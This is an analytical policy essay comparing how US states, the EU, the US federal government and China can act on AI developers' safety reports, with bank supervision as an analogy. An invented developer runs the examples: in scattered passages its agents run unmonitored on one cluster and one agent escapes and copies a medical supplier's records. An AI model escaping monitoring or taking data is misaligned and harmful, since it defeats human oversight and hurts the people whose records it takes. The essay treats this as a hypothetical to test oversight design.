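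What a regulator can do also depends heavily on how the company worded its promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

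An investigation can stay secret for a long time, but a penalty normally becomes public because the attorney general has to go to court to seek it. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws take effect in January 2027.

### A truthful report of a danger that breaks no rule

Suppose, for example, that Larkfield uses its model internally. The model scored 74 per cent on hacking tasks, below the 80 per cent that triggers extra safeguards, but Larkfield accurately tells California that the model could probably break into a hospital network. Larkfield has sent its summary, told the truth and followed its framework, so the attorney general has no violation to pursue under SB 53.

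State officials could call Larkfield or ask the legislature to change the law. A persuasive call may well have some effect, but the company could lawfully ignore it. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The most serious weakness of the state laws is that an honest developer could report an unforeseen danger to all three states without giving any of them the power to respond. Reports of dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the rules are the ones most worth having.

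### The EU's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission a set of powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. For a model like Larkfield's, if Larkfield sold it in Europe, the usual sequence would be as follows:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office may begin with an informal "structured dialogue". The Commission can then require the documents that the Act obliges Larkfield to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request has to give its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
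2. **Evaluation of the model (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Larkfield must provide access, which can extend to the source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require Larkfield to comply with the Act. If the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require Larkfield to reduce that risk. It can also require Larkfield to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
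4. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine Larkfield up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deliberate or negligent violation. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. The Commission can fine a company without going through every step first. If Larkfield gave a misleading answer to an information request, the Commission could fine it for the answer alone, up to the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules.

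These powers cover all four failures, though not equally well. If a report is missing, the Commission can demand its contents and fine the developer for refusing. To fine a developer for a false report, the Commission only has to show negligence. Broken commitments are more complicated because the Code of Practice is voluntary. If Larkfield signed the Code and then broke a promise, the Commission would still have to show that Larkfield had violated the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The broken promise would be good evidence, but Larkfield could argue that it met this requirement in another way.

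The EU differs most from the American states when a truthful report describes a danger. Developers set their own thresholds in both systems, but in the EU the AI Office can overrule a developer's conclusion that a risk is acceptable. Larkfield might explain in its Model Report why it considers the hacking risk acceptable at 74 per cent, below its own threshold of 80. The AI Office could still disagree, run its own tests and require stronger safeguards.

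The Commission began using the first of these powers in late August 2026 by requesting information from developers. It may send a request simply to learn how a company complies, without accusing it of anything. The request still has some force because the company risks a fine if it answers carelessly. A market restriction would probably take much longer, since the AI Office would first have to build a case that could survive a court challenge.

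The Commission also has to be willing to use these powers. Most of the developers are American, and President Trump threatened trade retaliation in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case. A company that expects its government to intervene may take the threat of a fine less seriously, however large the legal maximum.

### What the penalties are worth to a large developer

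For a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion, a $3 million penalty in Illinois is 0.006 per cent of turnover, or about half an hour's sales. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, or 0.73 per cent of turnover. The EU maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Now suppose the developer could keep a safety promise only by delaying a new model for a week. Its total weekly turnover is about $960 million, but customers would go on paying for its existing models during the delay. If the new model would bring in a tenth of sales, the delay would cost at most $96 million. The real cost would be lower, because some customers would buy a week later and the company would lose only the profit on any lost sales.

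Even so, $96 million is 32 times the Illinois penalty. A manager who cared only about money would break the promise even if she were certain the state would catch her.

Usually she would not be certain of being punished, which weakens every penalty. If the chance of detection and punishment is one in five, a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $300 million and a $3 million penalty has one of $600,000. The last column of the table shows how likely punishment would have to be for the expected cost of the maximum penalty to exceed the $96 million.

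| Penalty | Status, December 2026 | Maximum | Share of turnover | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one later violation | Enacted, from 1 January 2027 | $3 million | 0.006% | Not enough even at 100% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | Proposed | $365 million | 0.73% | 26% |
| EU AI Act | In force | $1.5 billion | 3% | 6.4% |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, so the actual chances of punishment would have to be higher. A fine of $150 million, a tenth of the EU maximum, would need a 64 per cent chance of punishment to have the same effect.

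The maximum state penalties could also be much larger, depending on how courts count violations. Larkfield's research group ran unmonitored for about 270 days. If that is one violation, the most Illinois could seek once its framework duty applies is $1 million. If each day is a violation, the limit is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 269, or $808 million in total. The Illinois act does not specify how to count them. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts by the day, but an attorney general seeking a serious penalty under state law would have to persuade a judge to do the same without such a clause.

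Beyond any legal penalty, a lawsuit by an attorney general could drive away the developer's customers or lead its board to replace the chief executive. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their AI acts, but the medical supplier whose records Larkfield's agent copied could still sue under ordinary law. These consequences probably matter more to a developer than a $3 million penalty, but they depend mostly on the public finding out, which a confidential report makes less likely.

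### Do penalties discourage honest reports?

A developer that admits a broken promise gives the regulator the evidence it needs to seek a penalty. Critics of penalties argue that companies will respond by writing vaguely or by not looking for problems they would have to report. Companies might also choose more lenient auditors. This objection has some merit under current state laws, as a simple calculation shows.

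In California, if Larkfield admits in June that it broke its framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. If it hides the problem and the state finds out, it risks up to $2 million, half for the broken framework and half for the false statement. Hiding is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. In Illinois, once the state's framework duty applies in 2028, the false statement could count as a later violation and bring the total to $4 million. Hiding would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 25 per cent.

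It is better to lower the penalty for companies that disclose a problem and correct it quickly than to remove penalties altogether. Removing them would encourage admissions, but it would leave developers little reason to keep their promises. If California cut the penalty by 90 per cent for prompt disclosure and correction, an admission would cost Larkfield at most $100,000. Hiding the problem would then pay only if the chance of discovery was below 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent under the Illinois figures.

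For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, the agency waives the punitive part of a fine if the company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

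Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which companies used this policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them or had promised them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside a credible threat of enforcement. However, pollution rules are more precise than most AI safety frameworks, so an AI developer could more easily argue that it had nothing to disclose.

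The state AI laws contain no such promise. Their good-faith exception protects a developer that makes an honest mistake about the facts, but not one that admits it broke a commitment. Because the size of the penalty depends on severity, attorneys general and courts can treat disclosure as a reason for a smaller one, but a company cannot count on that when it decides what to write. The EU offers somewhat more. During the structured dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

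A rule could instead stop regulators from basing penalties on the report itself, as an Australian recommendation proposed for certain compulsory disclosures. That gives a company more certainty than a penalty discount, but it is likely to lead to long arguments about whether the regulator would have found the same evidence without the report. A company could also disclose a serious problem mainly to make a later case against it harder. A discount tied to correction avoids most of this, because the company has to fix the problem to get it.

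Under a rule like the environmental one, Larkfield's head of safety would have had a strong argument to take to her managers when she discovered the unmonitored cluster in April. If Larkfield reported the gap within three weeks and installed the software by June, it would owe little or nothing, and its June summary would be true. If it waited until an agent escaped in August, it would lose the protection and face penalties for both the gap and the false summary. The rule would also have to deny protection to a company that disclosed the same gap every quarter and never closed it.

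## Does power over a model's release make reports effective?

A government that controls a model's release can get answers from a developer without proving that the developer broke a rule. The developer has to satisfy officials before it can sell the model, so each unanswered question delays the sale. Chinese law has given officials this power over public chatbots since 2023. The US government gained a similar power in June 2026, without a licensing law, and used it on Anthropic and OpenAI, which both responded within days. But a report is effective only if officials base their decision on its contents. Nobody outside the US government can tell whether American officials did so, and China's reports mostly cover illegal content rather than catastrophic risks.

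### How a licence changes the developer's position

Release permission is a government's power, formal or in practice, to decide whether a developer may release or use a model. Suppose an official doubts Larkfield's statement that monitoring covers all its agents. Under the state laws, someone has to find evidence that the statement is false and take it to court. With release permission, the official can ask Larkfield for a list of the agents it is running and a list of those it monitors, and hold up the new model until she has both. A fifth of the running agents are missing from the second list, and Larkfield must explain why.

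The delay can cost far more than a state penalty. In the earlier example, the developer has $50 billion in turnover and its new model would bring in a tenth of sales. Waiting 30 days would cost it at most $411 million in sales, while the maximum penalty for a later violation in Illinois is $3 million.

One way governments can use this power is to license the company. They decide whether its managers, security and controls are good enough for it to build frontier models, much as they do before chartering a bank. Officials can later threaten to withdraw the licence, but withdrawing it over one unmonitored cluster would take every Larkfield product off the market, so managers may reasonably doubt that officials would do it.

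When officials must approve each model, they can refuse one release without restricting the rest of the developer's business, so the report on that model matters a great deal. The report has less influence once the model is released, unless officials can also withdraw the approval.

A government can instead let companies release models freely and keep an emergency power to stop a release. The government then has to justify using that power, and a vague report helps the developer because it gives officials little to act on.

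Requiring approval for a release makes reports less candid, because companies will write them to get that approval. Officials therefore need their own tests or an independent auditor to check the reports.

### The American events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the White House began work on an order about such models. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders could use it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump cancelled the signing because he feared the text would slow American companies. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

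Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The section of the order that covers the review does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

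Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a letter dated 12 June, it required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

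Commerce often tells a company privately that it needs a licence, for instance to sell chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The order relied partly on the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, yet it applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

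Anthropic and the government give different accounts of the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it, because such letters do not require their review.

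On 26 June the US Commerce Department let named organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively.

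Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The government approved customers one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default" but expected the limited preview to be the quickest way to a broad launch. The administration cleared that launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

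Officials finished the review framework in early August and discussed it with leading developers at the White House, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. The person said the framework does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit models for up to 30 days of review shortly before launch.

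### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The government set the standard, chose the early users and decided when GPT-5.6 could go to everyone. Kessler gave this view some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take the order's voluntary route.

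A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. No statute requires a developer to submit a model, and the June order creates no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements giving a federal agency access to major new models, so voluntary sharing predates the export controls.

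It seems fair to say that OpenAI in effect needed the government's permission to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until officials agreed. It had just seen a rival lose two products overnight, so it could hardly treat the request as an ordinary favour. But the Center for American Progress goes too far when it says that the administration is punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before launching Fable 5, and the review framework did not yet exist.

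That account also reveals a weakness in the American approach. Anthropic says that government testers and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. If cooperation on that scale did not protect the company from an abrupt order based on a late tip, other companies may conclude that careful reporting would do little to protect them. Kessler's version would be more reassuring, but the government has not published the evaluation he described.

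It is harder to say how much control remains in December. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and its coverage was unclear. The September White House accord relies on auditors and company boards instead. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the signatories set dates for those controls at a meeting on 3 December. Neither the accord nor the meeting took away Commerce's ability to send another letter.

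The government may also struggle to assess the reports it receives. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House as well. This could give the centre's findings more influence, or make it easier for political staff to soften them.

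### China's filing system

China's rules are public and compulsory. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers chatbots open to the general public. The company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and that office passes the application to the national office. Although this is called a filing, a company that needs one cannot lawfully launch the service until the authorities accept it.

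The application includes the assessment report, the terms for users, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company can write the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. A technical document from 2024 sets the pass marks, and a revised version became a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, reviewers check answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

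Authorities do turn companies away. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt and was not given a clear explanation. It asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt, after several months. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of the services it accepts but not the number it refuses, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

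The system gives reports force, but over a different set of dangers. The 2024 document lists 31 risks to test for, including political subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of privacy. It tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for these. A government framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but companies don't have to follow it. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a company doesn't have to file a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

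China shows that a government can process several hundred applications under standard tests, but its officials mostly check answers they can read and judge. Deciding whether a model could take over a hospital's network requires scarcer skills and usually much more time.

### Three designs for an emergency order

American proposals would mostly leave the release decision with the developer and let the government stop a model in an emergency. They differ mainly on how long officials can act before a court becomes involved.

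Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. A developer that disobeyed could be penalized up to $10 million per violation per day.

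ARI would give officials much less time to act without a court. Named senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold it, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is a lower standard than showing that the conclusion is probably right.

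Anthropic has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under the bill only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because in June an order that no judge had approved kept it from selling Fable 5 for more than two weeks. But it said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

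| | June 2026 export-control letter | FRONTIER Act, July version | ARI blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Withdrawn 30 June | Proposed; under revision | Proposed | Private draft |
| Who stops the model | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Named senior officials | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When a court considers it | If someone sues | If the developer challenges it | After officials ask for an extension, within 72 hours | Before the model stops |
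| What officials must show | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause |

Suppose an IVO concludes on Monday morning that a Larkfield model could soon break into hospital networks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO has until Thursday morning to refer its finding, and the secretary can stop the model that day. By following a provisional order with a final one, he could keep the model off for 135 days without a new finding. Under ARI's plan, an examiner reports the danger at once and officials can stop the model on Monday, but they must be ready to go to court by Thursday. Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluator also has until Thursday morning to report, and the model keeps running until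 a judge rules.

ARI's design seems the best of the three. Judges can act within hours, but they may not understand a new hacking technique that quickly, and the damage could happen while they learn. Forty-five days is a long time for an order based on a preliminary view. Under ARI's 72-hour design, officials can stop an attack but must put their reasons in writing while the evidence is fresh.

The FRONTIER Act's process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another letter like June's, because Commerce justified that letter by the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. To make every emergency order go through the new process, Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls.

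### How an audit report could supply the evidence

An official seeking an order has to show what the model can do, how it could cause harm and why the harm is imminent. An Illinois-style compliance audit would help mainly with showing how the model could cause harm. Larkfield's auditor could prove from server logs that a fifth of the agents ran without monitoring, but the company could reply that those agents were harmless. An IVO's assessment could add test results showing that the same model broke into a copy of a hospital network. If the logs also showed that an agent had probed outside systems the night before, the official would have a strong case.

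To be useful, a report has to keep the underlying evidence. A judge can conclude very little from a statement that safeguards are inadequate without the test conditions, the relevant logs, the main uncertainty and the name of someone who can answer questions. Larkfield needs the same information to show that an engineer misread the log or that the company fixed the flaw on Tuesday.

Even if Illinois had the power to stop a model, the redacted copy it will receive would often contain too little detail for this purpose. An annual audit might also describe a version that Larkfield no longer runs. Under ARI's plan, examiners would have to report an imminent danger immediately, even when Larkfield had followed every rule, and officials could base an order on that finding. This would give officials a way to act on an honest report of an unforeseen danger, which the state laws don't provide.

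A written assessment would also have improved the June decision. If Commerce had given Anthropic a short technical report, the company could have repeated the test on Fable 5 and on rival models. The government might still have been right to act, but both sides would have been arguing about the same result.

### Delay, favouritism and new competitors

Every review delays good uses of a model along with bad ones. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help attackers, but it can also help the hospital fix those flaws. OpenAI made this argument about GPT-5.6, saying that such access controls keep the best tools from cyber defenders. Giving defenders early access reduces the problem, and a short head start for hospitals may make the public release safer.

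The burden of a review also depends on what happens when officials miss their deadline. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require an NSA review of up to 30 days, extendable by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government failed to finish on time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also proposes release by default when the time runs out.

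That rule protects companies from an agency that does not answer, but it could reward a developer for answering slowly. If Larkfield takes three weeks to produce its list of monitored agents, officials have nine days left in the first period to read it. A fair rule would pause the period until the developer answers.

Favouritism is a more serious danger, because confidential reports and secret criteria make it very hard to detect. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access to models and finds no published criteria for joining them. A government could give early access to its political allies, or hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor's, and outsiders would not have the documents to compare the two decisions.

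O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that, on the day of the June order, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The letter that followed is consistent with the warning but does not prove it. OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract, also had to limit a release two weeks later.

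Officials could reduce this risk without publishing the developers' reports. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long used public thresholds while the government's methods stayed secret. Officials could similarly tell developers which hacking abilities trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. The government could also publish how long each review took and whether it ended in a release, conditions or a refusal.

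Secret rules favour large companies. Nolan reports that only a handful of developers attended the August briefing, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. Their models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. That spares smaller companies a review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The exemption also covers the downloadable Chinese models that worry Washington most. A recall would do little about copies that people have already saved.

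### Use inside the company before release

Control over release comes too late if a model does damage while its developer is using it internally. Larkfield's agent copied the medical supplier's records without anyone releasing a model. Under the August framework, officials reportedly see a model only when it is nearly ready to launch, and by then Larkfield's staff may have used it for months. The framework would limit employees' access during the review, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites, but this limit would cover at most the last 30 days before launch.

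The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would both let officials stop internal use in an emergency, if they knew about the danger. Requiring approval before any internal use would give them earlier warning, but it could make them responsible for thousands of routine experiments. A narrower rule would require a developer to send officials the results of its hacking and loss-of-control tests before it lets a new model run agents with internet access. Larkfield could keep testing the model in isolation while officials read the results. Before the first agent went online, it would have to say whether the monitoring software was installed on every cluster.

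## How do bank supervisors get results from reports the public never sees?

American bank supervisors can inspect a bank at any time, even when it isn't seeking approval for anything. They describe its weaknesses in confidential reports. The bank has a reason to fix those weaknesses, because supervisors can otherwise issue a public order, fine the bank, remove its managers and finally close it. Research suggests that this supervision makes banks safer on average, but it did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023, when 31 supervisory findings were still open. Similar supervision of AI developers would cover the models they use internally as well as the ones they release.

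### The public report and the confidential one

Every quarter, each insured bank files a Report of Condition and Income, or Call Report. It lists the bank's loans, bonds, deposits, profits and capital under standard headings, and anyone can read nearly all of it online. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it shows how much the bank can lose before depositors are in danger.

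These figures leave out a lot. Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank supervision until 2017, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that an investor can see how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully it checked the borrowers. Careless loans can look healthy for years, until property prices fall.

Examiners go into the bank to read loan files, test its risk models and question its staff. They work for a state agency or one of three federal ones: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and the largest have teams of examiners who monitor them all year.

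Examiners give the bank a CAMELS rating in their report. They score it from 1 (best) to 5 overall and on each of the six areas the letters stand for: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They also list supervisory findings, which they call "matters requiring attention". The bank may not publish any of this without the agency's permission.

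### One weakness, step by step

Suppose an examiner at Mossgate, an invented bank with $20 billion in assets, reads its plan for a run on deposits. The plan assumes that customers would withdraw at most 5 per cent of their money in a month. But a few hundred companies hold most of the deposits, and they could all leave in a day. Supervisors can respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. **Finding.** The examiner tells Mossgate's board to correct the plan by September. Missing the deadline carries no penalty in itself.
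2. **Private agreement.** In October, with the plan unchanged, the directors sign a memorandum of understanding that lists what they will do and when. No court would enforce it, but breaking it helps the agency to justify an order.
3. **Public order.** The agency orders Mossgate to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. It can also require the bank to hold more cash or stop growing.
4. **Penalty.** If Mossgate breaks the order, the agency can fine it. The worst violations cost up to $1 million a day before adjustment for inflation, the same basic rate as in the FRONTIER Act.
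5. **Removal of managers.** The agency can dismiss a director or executive and ban that person from banking, but it has to prove serious personal misconduct.
6. **Loss of insurance or charter.** The FDIC can end Mossgate's deposit insurance, or the authority that chartered the bank can close it. Few customers would keep their money in an uninsured bank, so either step would finish it.

Supervisors can skip steps if the danger is urgent. The middle steps are fairly recent. Tarullo explains that for about a century the OCC's main legal power was to close a bank, which was far too drastic for most problems. He adds that a bank that had broken no law could ignore an examiner's advice. Congress added orders and removals in 1966 and wider powers to fine in 1978. If a government could only withdraw an AI developer's licence, its penalty would also be too drastic for most problems.

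Bank supervisors have a form of release permission too, because a bank needs approval to merge or open branches. Tarullo says banks may work much harder on their supervisors' concerns when they have a merger awaiting approval.

### What happens without a decision

After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress made some consequences automatic when a bank's capital falls below set levels, whatever examiners think of its managers. Suppose a bank has $900 million of capital, or 4.5 per cent of its assets, and then loses $120 million on bad loans. Its capital falls to $780 million, or 3.9 per cent. Because the minimum is 4 per cent, the bank must limit its growth and produce a recovery plan, generally within 45 days. If it loses another $400 million, its capital falls below 2 per cent of assets, and regulators normally have 90 days to close it or take it over.

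| Trigger | What follows automatically | What needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital below the minimum | Recovery plan, limits on growth and dividends | Replacing managers or forcing a sale, as capital falls further |
| Capital at 2 per cent of assets or less | Closure or takeover, normally within 90 days | Any other remedy |
| Poor CAMELS rating | Higher insurance premiums; for the worst ratings, official approval of new directors and senior managers | The rating itself, and any agreement or order |
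| Supervisory finding still open | Nothing | Every further step |

Officials often put off acting in the hope that a bank's problems will pass, and automatic rules prevent this. *The Truth About Banking Regulation?*, in The New Republic, cites GAO figures on a sample of 72 savings banks that regulators knew to be in trouble in the 1980s. About half received only a warning, and 70 per cent of those left their problems uncorrected. But an automatic rule works only if the number it depends on is right, and ignoring a finding triggers no automatic response.

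### Does supervision make banks safer?

Supervisors watch risky banks more closely, so comparing closely watched banks with others is misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by matching similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Records of staff time showed that the largest banks in each of the 12 districts got extra attention, even after allowing for their size and risk. A medium-sized bank could therefore get more attention in a district where it was among the largest than in one where it was not. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but were no less profitable and grew just as fast.

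That last result matters for AI because it suggests that regulators can supervise a company more closely without slowing it down. But the banks may have been more careful because examiners were often there, not because of the confidential findings.

In 1983 a regional regulator of savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its examiners left instead of moving. A second study, Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that savings banks in that region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere and were more likely to fail.

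Supervisors also differ in how strictly they apply the same rules. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed timetable, so neither the bank nor the agencies choose who comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers traced the difference partly to the weight that state examiners gave the local economy and partly to state examiners' resources. They found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

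California's officials could face similar pressure, since several frontier developers are large local employers and taxpayers. A federal supervisor would probably face less of it, though the federal government has its own reasons to protect the industry.

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB served technology start-ups, which deposited the money they raised from investors and spent it over the following years. The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. At the end of 2022, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. Customers with uninsured deposits had a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

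The bonds were safe from default, but they lost value when interest rates rose because new bonds then paid more. SVB's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in rates cut their value by roughly 6 per cent. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds that it intends to hold until they are repaid. By late 2022 SVB reported about $15 billion of capital, but at market prices it had about minus $3 billion. Its official capital ratios stayed well above the minimum, so none of the automatic steps applied.

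The Call Reports showed much of this. In *Failure of SVB Oversight*, Rosengren and Comati (2026) trace the same combination of bonds and uninsured deposits back to 2009. Yet every year from 2017 to 2021, examiners rated SVB 2 (satisfactory) overall and 1, the top score, for liquidity.

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, according to the Risk.net article *SVB failure signals Fed's need for a speed rethink*. This growth moved the bank to the Federal Reserve's team for larger institutions. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the earlier team had too few examiners and that the handover went badly, according to The American Prospect (2026). In June 2021, the Federal Reserve's board approved SVB's purchase of Boston Private, another bank with large uninsured deposits. Rosengren and Comati argue that the board should first have required SVB to test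 whether it could survive heavy withdrawals.

In 2021 the new team issued six citations over how SVB managed itself and prepared for shocks, according to Smith, Masters and colleagues. But the bank did not get its next rating until 17 August 2022, in a letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) released after the bank failed. The letter, which relied on work done during 2021, lowered the overall and management scores to 3 (less than satisfactory) but left liquidity at 2.

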